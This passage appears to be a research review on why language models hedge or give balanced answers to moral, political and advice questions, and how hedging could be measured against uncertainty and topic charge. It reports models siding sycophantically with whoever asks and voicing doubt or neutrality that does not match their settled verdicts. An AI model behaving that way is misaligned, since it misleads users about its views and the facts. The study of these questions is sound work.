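Base models are also hard to compare with chat models because they are not trained to follow a conversation format. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares base and chat versions of Olmo 3 on moral choices, but can give both the same question only as plain text to complete. That format measures chat models inaccurately, so the paper reports its base-model result as a description, not a valid comparison. The same doubt applies to the base version of Llama in Cheung and colleagues' last experiment. A base model that processes the question poorly might answer almost at random, and so show no bias.

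### OpenAI's models in 2022 and 2023

Researchers can also follow one company's released models over time. *AI in the Gray* (Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) tested a series of OpenAI models in May 2023 on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test. The models had to choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". ChatGPT had avoided a direct answer only four times when Rozado gave it the same test in December 2022, but by May gpt-3.5-turbo agreed or disagreed directly with only a small proportion of the statements. When asked about protectionism, it replied that as an AI language model it had no personal opinions, and then set out economists' differing views.

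The researchers also asked the models roughly 2,800 questions from the debating site Kialo, without answer options. Older models took sides freely. For example, text-davinci-001 answered that every human should have the right to decide when and how to die. The share of plain "yes" or "no" answers generally fell with each newer model, which the researchers interpreted as a growing understanding of controversy.

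Two of their own results don't fit that reading well. Text-davinci-003 took sides far more than its place in the sequence would suggest. Its answers also made up Alpaca, the dataset that left Bhatia and colleagues' student models supportive instead of neutral. Microsoft's Bing AI ran on the more capable GPT-4 but gave more "yes" or "no" answers than gpt-3.5-turbo. Whether a model took sides evidently depended on how a company had trained or set it up, and not just on how well it understood the subject. Some of the earliest models in the series often returned nothing on the Political Compass, perhaps because they could not follow the instructions.

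GPT-4 became much less likely to answer opinion questions between March and June 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the two versions the same 1,506 questions from public opinion polls and told them to pick the best single option. The March version answered 97.6% of the questions directly, compared with 22.1% for the June version. When asked about America's future importance in the world, the March version answered that it would decline, whereas the June version called the question subjective and wrote "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

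GPT-3.5 moved slightly the other way and answered almost every question in both months. This seems to contradict Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that a version of the same model avoided answering most Political Compass questions that May. The two tests used different questions and instructions, which was apparently enough to produce the opposite result, so a rate of direct answers means little outside the test that produced it.

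OpenAI's rule against taking positions on controversial topics does not readily explain GPT-4's change, because OpenAI had given reviewers that rule in 2022, before either version came out. The rule also does not explain why GPT-3.5 did not change in the same way. New refusal data may explain GPT-4's change. On 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 21% to 5%, and Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had strengthened its safety measures. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%, in line with its greater willingness to give opinions.

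Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. When they told it not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" when answering sensitive questions, the March version complied 74% of the time and the June version 19%. If the same thing happened on the opinion survey, GPT-4 may have had as strong a tendency to withhold its opinion in March as in June, but been more likely to follow the instruction to pick an option.

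Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right, because OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed and may have changed several things at once. Ghafouri and colleagues' series has the same weakness, and its models also differed in size and ability. To identify the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain one of the versions with only one part of the training changed, or at least publish results from before and after each training step.

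### The template since 2023

Newer models seem readier to choose when a question demands it. Neuman and colleagues first asked their eight models to analyse each dilemma, then pressed any that had not chosen. All eight eventually said that a man may steal a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife, even Mistral Medium 3.1, which would not choose in the trolley problem. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally replied that as an AI they had no personal feelings or moral preferences, and the researchers then used a standard follow-up prompt to get a choice. Gpt-3.5-turbo declined to choose far more often on the Political Compass.

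Huang's work also suggests that recent models' verdicts are usually clear. He let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models judge which side each had taken. Two families of judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies both had scored, and never recorded opposite verdicts for the same reply. But the models were asked for a decision, so this doesn't show how often they would have given one unprompted.

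Models still hedge. Those that Neuman and colleagues tested often began by saying that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution, and often ended by asking what the user thought. But the disclaimer now tends to come before an answer instead of replacing it. Responses that give only a disclaimer are therefore probably rarer, while the caveats and the survey of views remain. The evidence for a trend is thin, because the older studies mostly used political statements and the newer ones mostly used moral dilemmas, where declining to choose may seem less natural.

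Companies also change their products without notice, as Neuman and colleagues observe, so even results for a named model hold only for a particular date. Chen and colleagues published their questions and GPT-4's replies, so anyone can put the same 1,506 questions to a current model and see whether the reticence of June 2023 on opinion polls has lasted. To test for balanced answers, a researcher would have to remove the answer options and the instruction to pick one, and let the models write freely.

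## Which causes produce hedging unrelated to real uncertainty

A count of balanced answers doesn't show whether the hedging follows human disagreement, the model's own uncertainty or topic charge. A researcher can separate these possibilities only by measuring all of them on the same questions:

1. Ask the model each question openly, without answer options, and score how much the reply hedges.
2. Find out how far people disagree about the answer.
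3. Rate how sensitive or emotional the topic is.
4. Make the model choose an answer many times, under several wordings, and record how often the choice changes.

The researcher then compares the hedging with each of the other three measures while holding the remaining two fixed. If hedging varies only with how charged the topic is, it is unrelated to real uncertainty, whether that means the model's uncertainty or people's disagreement.

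### Scoring the replies

Counting hedge words can miss a "many perspectives" answer entirely. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how tentative models sounded by counting words such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracting words such as "perhaps" and "seems", and dividing by the length of the text. "Some people stress bodily autonomy, others the life of the fetus" contains no words of either kind, so it would score as neither confident nor tentative, even though it gives no verdict.

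Judges therefore have to read each reply for a verdict, and even people find this hard. In a study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two annotators sorted 100 free-form replies into five verdicts, including "no verdict", and agreed on only 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when the question was whether the reply blamed the person telling the story. Ambiguous replies were overrepresented in the sample, so agreement on ordinary replies may be higher.

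### Separating disagreement from charge

*DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023) rates disagreement separately from emotional charge. The researchers took 29,201 questions from Quora and assigned each to five annotators, who judged how likely it was to provoke a strong emotional reaction from the public and how likely people were to hold opposing opinions. The paper gives an example of each combination.

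| | People hold opposing opinions | People mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Strong emotional reaction | Does God exist? | Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason? |
| Weak emotional reaction | What breed of dogs are most cheerful? | Is the Earth flat? |

The question about harming someone for no reason is almost the same as the question about cruelty for fun. A model that hedged where people disagree and a model that hedged on charged topics would both hedge on the question about God, but the first would also hedge on the one about dogs, and the second on the one about harm.

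The ratings are based on annotators' guesses about how the Western public would react, which are less reliable than a poll. The annotators also often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.35 for both ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sun and colleagues also used a language model to screen for harmful content such as violence and self-harm, and it flagged 11.4% of the sampled questions. This screening may have reduced the number of emotional questions with agreed answers, which are the most important ones for this test.

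### Measuring the model's own uncertainty

The usual method comes from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They wrote each moral scenario in six forms, using three question styles and both orders of the two possible actions, and had the model answer each form several times. From the share of answers, p, that chose each action, they calculated the entropy:

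H = −[ p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ ].

The entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same action and 1 if it splits evenly. A split of 80% to 20% gives about 0.72.

High entropy can have two causes. A model might split evenly between two actions under every wording, or it might always choose whichever action comes first. In the second case, it looks certain under any single wording, but each action averages 50% over both orders, so the entropy is 1. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report how much the answers vary between wordings.

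Asking a model the same question in the same words can make its judgments look more stable than they are. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had four models assign blame. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts. When the researchers had the stories retold from another point of view, it changed 17.2% of its verdicts. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because a retelling can subtly change how responsible a person seems.

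Forcing a choice may create a verdict the model would not otherwise give. On a sample of the dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared structured instructions with a prompt that contained only the story. With only the story, 21.0% of replies gave no verdict, compared with 0.2% when the instructions asked for an explanation and then a verdict. Forcing a choice also made the models harsher. They blamed the storyteller alone in 38.2% of replies under the standard instructions, compared with 9.2% when given only the story.

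*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) found the same problem with abstract values. It asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, but also let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral. A test with only two options would have recorded every one of those answers as a preference. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) told four models to take a clear stance on moral scenarios and found their answers generally consistent across repeats. A prompt that forbids neutrality can't show whether a model would have taken that stance without being told to.

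If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a scenario, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a 50–50 split for that form. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in a survey, but a study of hedging that did the same would count refusals as maximum uncertainty, which would create part of the correlation the study was meant to test.

Training can also change hedging and measured uncertainty at the same time. For *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind had a small Gemma model write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, compare them in pairs and learn from the winners. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios, and 25.5% of its replies to everyday requests for advice were indirect. After training, the figures were 6.6% and 6.2%. Four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, cut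 them to 2.1% and 0.1%. A change in style could explain both declines, so comparing these versions doesn't show that hedging depends on uncertainty or the reverse. Comparing different questions within one version of a model is safer.

### A worked example

The choice of questions can mislead a researcher even when the measures are perfect. Suppose a model's hedging depends almost entirely on how charged the topic is, and a researcher tests the model with one of two sets of 200 questions.

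| Kind of question | Replies that hedge | Questions in set A | Questions in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, model unsettled | 90% | 50 | 80 |
| Charged, model settled | 88% | 50 | 20 |
| Uncharged, model unsettled | 12% | 50 | 20 |
| Uncharged, model settled | 10% | 50 | 80 |

In both sets, half the questions are charged, the model is unsettled on half, and half the replies hedge. The correlation between hedging and either property therefore equals the hedging rate on questions with that property minus the rate on questions without it.

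In set A, the model's hedging correlates with whether a question is charged (0.78) but hardly at all with whether the model is unsettled on it (0.02). It hedges on 89% of charged questions and 11% of uncharged ones, compared with 51% of the questions on which it is unsettled and 49% of those on which it is settled.

In set B, most of the charged questions are also ones on which the model is unsettled. The hedging rates are now:

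- unsettled: (80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.12) / 100 = 74.4%
- settled: (20 × 0.88 + 80 × 0.10) / 100 = 25.6%

The correlation between hedging and uncertainty is therefore about 0.49, although the model's behavior has not changed. A researcher who reported only this figure would conclude that the hedging was fairly informative. Among charged questions alone, and among uncharged questions alone, the gap is the same 2 points as in set A. With charge held fixed, the correlation is about 0.03.

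Set B is more like real life, because the questions that upset people are often hard. A random sample of users' moral questions would probably contain few like the one about torturing a cat, where the topic is charged but the model is settled. With only 20 such questions and one reply to each, chance could move the gap among charged questions by about 16 percentage points either way. The researcher therefore has to seek out the rarer combinations, including dull questions on which the model is unsettled, such as whether to tell a friend that their novel is boring.

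Human disagreement can mislead in the same way. Adding it to the design doubles the number of combinations to eight.

### What each cause predicts

The proposed causes predict different patterns of hedging. Hedging caused by pooled ratings or by principles against giving offence should depend on how people react to an answer, while hedging caused by refusal spill-over should depend on how closely a question resembles a declined request. A student model that copies a teacher model's hedging may learn to hedge on questions that were difficult for the teacher, even if they aren't difficult for the student.

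| Cause | What hedging should follow | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings | Disagreement among the raters | Balanced answers are as common where raters agree as where they are divided |
| Principles that minimise objections | How much more offence a verdict would cause than a balanced answer | The model hedges where a verdict would offend almost nobody and a list of views would offend many |
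| Refusal spill-over | Resemblance to refused requests | Removing violent or criminal wording, while keeping the moral issue, leaves hedging unchanged |
| Distillation | The teacher's habits, and at best the teacher's uncertainty | After training on the same prompts, students of a hedging teacher and a decisive teacher hedge equally often |

None of these causes depends directly on the student model's own uncertainty, so any of them can produce hedging unrelated to that uncertainty. They differ in whether the hedging would still reflect human disagreement. Pooled ratings and an accurate judge of offence would mostly produce hedging on abortion and plain answers on cruelty. Refusal spill-over could produce hedging on cruelty because the question mentions violence. A student model could learn either pattern from its teacher.

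The table describes the simplest version of each cause. An observation in the last column would not rule out a version in which a crude reward model or a mistaken judge also favours balance on settled questions. The test also can't separate causes that predict the same pattern. For example, a written rule to stay neutral on contested topics would produce nearly the same pattern as pooled ratings, and only a training experiment could distinguish the two.

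Under all of these causes, hedging would probably still have a raw correlation with the model's uncertainty. When people disagree about a question, the base model's training text usually contains that disagreement, so the model may well be less certain of the answer.

Training can instead tie a model's hedging to its own uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) sorted factual answers by the model's confidence, attached a matching phrase to each level, and fine-tuned the model on the results. In one version, the phrases ranged from "highly improbable" to "definite". A 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored about 0.8 out of 1 on a measure of how well its wording matched its confidence, and a different set of phrases worked equally well. The method needs only the model's confidence, not correct answers, so in principle a developer could apply it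 to moral verdicts.

### Evidence from MoralChoice and DELPHI

Scherrer and colleagues built a survey called MoralChoice and gave it to 28 models in 2023. It has 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Because ambiguity and the models' own uncertainty occurred together, any extra hedging on the ambiguous scenarios could have been a response to either one.

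Seven models were exceptions, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3. Their average entropy on the ambiguous scenarios was 0.7, equivalent to a split of about 80% to 20%. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 each chose to refuse the dying mother's request at least 75% of the time. These are rare cases in which a question is difficult for people but the model is fairly settled. If these models also gave balanced answers to open-ended questions, their hedging would not reflect their own uncertainty.

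MoralChoice can't show whether they did. Some commercial models at first declined to answer a small number of scenarios, so Scherrer and colleagues told them not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. This worked, but it removed the refusals that a study of hedging would need to count.

Scherrer and colleagues suspect that safety procedures, including training on human preferences, made these models choose firmly. If they are right, post-training may weaken the link between hedging and uncertainty, both by teaching a model to withhold its verdict in free answers and by making the same verdict firmer when someone demands it. Slocum and colleagues calculated that preference optimisation can turn a modest lead for one answer into near-certainty. A firm forced choice may therefore show how strongly training sharpened the model's answers but be little evidence of how good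 its reasons are.

Sun and colleagues put DELPHI's questions to models without answer options, which is closer to what the test requires, but they used only the 2,281 questions that scored high for both emotion and disagreement. An automated judge rated 99% of GPT-4's answers as covering opposing views comprehensively. Nobody knows how often GPT-4 would have listed opposing views on whether it is okay to harm someone for no reason. The ratings for that question and thousands of others are public, so a researcher could easily run the comparison.

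The results somewhat support distillation as a cause. The table shows how often each model opened with "As an AI language model" and how often its answer was comprehensive.

| Model | Opened with the disclaimer | Comprehensive answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | 99.0% |
| Falcon 40B | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.9% | 33.3% |
| Dolly 12B | 0% | 17.0% |

The chat versions of Falcon had learned from data that included ChatGPT's dialogues. Dolly had learned from about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, and it never used the "AI language model" disclaimer. Since all the models answered the same questions, the gap can't come from how much people disagree about the questions or how charged the topics are. The models also differed in size and base model, which could explain much of the difference in comprehensive answers,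 but size alone seems less likely to teach a model to call itself an AI language model.

### Does stated doubt match internal uncertainty?

No known study tests moral hedging directly. Such a study would score balanced answers in free replies, measure the same model's uncertainty on the same questions, and control for how charged the topic is. The closest evidence comes from factual questions and from studies that measured some of these things but did not compare them.

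On factual questions, hedging is a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones, but three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The wording scored 0.56 as a way of telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures compare hedging with correctness, and a model can be wrong without being unsure. But training could most easily teach a model when to hedge on factual questions, so it would be surprising if hedging closely matched uncertainty on moral ones.

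A model may also have a usable signal of uncertainty and fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes tests with increasing penalties for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence stayed stable and still separated better answers from worse ones, but the models did not decline to answer when declining was the better choice. The opposite failure, withholding a verdict the model is sure of, would need the same kind of gap between signal and behaviour.

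Outside morals and politics, the more common complaint seems to be that models hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Models show the same tendency in some moral choices. In the kidney-allocation dilemmas of *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could choose to flip a coin between two patients, but they rarely expressed indecision, while people did so much more often. These choices are difficult and emotionally charged, so a charged question doesn't always produce hedging. The format may explain part of this, because a model that picks from a list can't write a paragraph about many perspectives, and choosing a coin flip commits it to an outcome, unlike answering "it depends".

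Other results suggest that a model's neutral answers partly reflect its uncertainty. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values by its stated preferences, and again by its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to state a preference for every pair of values. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" and the researchers left those pairs out. Leaving out pairs at random should not have raised the correlation, so the model apparently chose "depends" more often where its preference was weak. Allowing neutral answers helped only for abstract values, though. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many did so too often to leave a meaningful ranking.

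Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also studied the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and found that verdicts were less stable when a model checked its conclusion or reconsidered its first judgment. On dilemmas where this happened under all three sets of instructions they tried, the verdict stayed the same across the instructions 38% of the time, compared with 76% where it never happened. A reply can leave this doubt out, and the researchers did not test whether it appeared in the wording that users see.

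Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, more than any other change to the stories, yet it made the explanations sound slightly more confident, not less. This effect was tiny, about one fewer hedge word per 1,200 words. A changed verdict also doesn't prove that the model was less sure of the new one.

The same project's data come close to providing the missing test. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva recorded three forced verdicts on almost every dilemma and free replies to a sample of them. If hedging follows the model's uncertainty, the 21% of free replies without a verdict should mostly be replies to dilemmas where the forced verdicts varied. Someone with the data could check this, although three verdicts per dilemma would measure uncertainty only roughly, and the dilemmas aren't rated for how charged they are.

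### Advice where people agree

Moral advice can test whether models hedge on settled questions, at least where a community strongly agrees on the answer. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared replies from four low-cost models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship-advice forum. The models saw only the post and wrote free-form replies. In one post, a woman said that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano said her frustration was understandable and suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries.

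That reply is hedging in the broader sense because it withholds a conclusion about the husband, though it isn't a balanced answer, since it lists no opposing views. To measure the pattern, van Nuenen counted words about leaving, such as "break up", and words about staying, such as "communicate" and "forgive". The leave ratio is the share of these words that concern leaving. He then selected 153 posts on which at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving, including cases of abuse, infidelity and threats to safety.

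| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, posts with strong consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Van Nuenen's figures support a weaker claim than his conclusion that the models apply the same ceiling to directive advice however clear the situation is. On the posts with strong consensus, every model's ratio rose by at least 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the Reddit comments, so the models' advice did respond to the situation. The gap between the models and the comments was bound to widen somewhat, because he selected those posts for the amount of leaving language in their comments. Still, the models' advice favored leaving far less than the comments did in the cases this community found clearest.

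A second comparison comes closer to separating caution from uncertainty. On 891 posts, all four models independently gave the problem a label that implied harm. Their average leave ratio on these posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the Reddit comments and 0.28 for the models on posts where none of them gave such a label. The models often identified harm without recommending that the person leave. But a model can be sure that a partner's behaviour is harmful and unsure whether leaving is safe or affordable, especially when the post gives only one side of the story. To tell whether caution or uncertainty explains the result, a researcher would have to make the same models choose between "leave" and "stay" on the same posts and measure how often their answers changed.

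The models could be blunter when told to answer as a commenter on the forum would, closing 48% of the gap in hedging and 38% of the gap in recommending exit. Van Nuenen considers safety training the most plausible reason for their default caution, but his comparison can't separate it from other influences. The caution fits a harmlessness principle well, since telling a stranger to end a marriage could do serious harm, but it could equally come from therapists' language in the base model's training text. Reddit's voters are also an extreme standard, because the forum rewards certainty and its users bear none of the consequences.

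Instead of hedging, a model can avoid an unwelcome verdict by siding with the person asking. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* reports tests on conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Before the researchers trained it further, the model sided with that person 75.0% of the time. When each party presented the same conflict in turn, it cleared both in 62.9% of cases. A study that counted only balanced answers would classify these replies as taking a position, although the verdict depended on who was asking.

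### When a balanced answer is honest

Someone could object that the model's own uncertainty is the wrong standard. If people are deeply divided on abortion, a balanced answer gives the user true and useful information about that division, even if the model picks one side 95% of the time when forced to choose. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that a model should acknowledge controversy partly to tell users that opposing opinions exist. OpenAI's concern about one company influencing millions of people also applies equally to a model that is sure of its verdict.

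This is a good defence of some hedges. Whether it covers a particular reply depends on what the reply claims.

| Wording | What it claims | When it is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| "People are deeply divided on this." | How people's opinions are spread | On abortion, but not on cruelty for fun |
| "I don't take sides on political questions." | What the model's policy is | Whenever the model follows that policy, however sure it is |
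| "I'm not sure what the right answer is." | How settled the model's verdict is | Only if its verdict wavers |
| "It depends on whether he has threatened you." | Which missing fact matters | If that fact would change the advice |
| "This is a complex issue with many perspectives." | Any of these, or none | The user can't tell |

The defence applies to a reply on abortion that describes the disagreement and gives the arguments, and it is strongest when the reply is open about withholding a view. It doesn't apply to a reply that expresses uncertainty when the model has a settled verdict. It also doesn't apply to a balanced answer about cruelty for fun, because people hardly disagree about that and a list of views would misrepresent what they think.

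Hedging on advice has a separate justification, because the model gets only one side of the story and may lack important facts. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) notes that philosophers distinguish uncertainty about the facts of a situation from uncertainty about the moral principle. A model that doesn't know whether the husband has been violent, or whether the wife has anywhere to go, has good reason to ask before recommending that she leave. It has much less reason to avoid saying that timing her trips to the grocery store is controlling, because that follows from what she has already written.

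A stronger version of the objection draws on the philosophy of peer disagreement, which asks whether learning that thoughtful people reject a view should make its holder less confident in it. If it should, a model that picks one side of the abortion debate 95% of the time when forced to choose may be too sure, and its balanced answer may express the right degree of doubt. The mismatch would then be a reason to distrust the forced choice. This argument applies only where thoughtful people disagree, so it can justify doubt about abortion or euthanasia but not about whether torturing a cat for fun is wrong.
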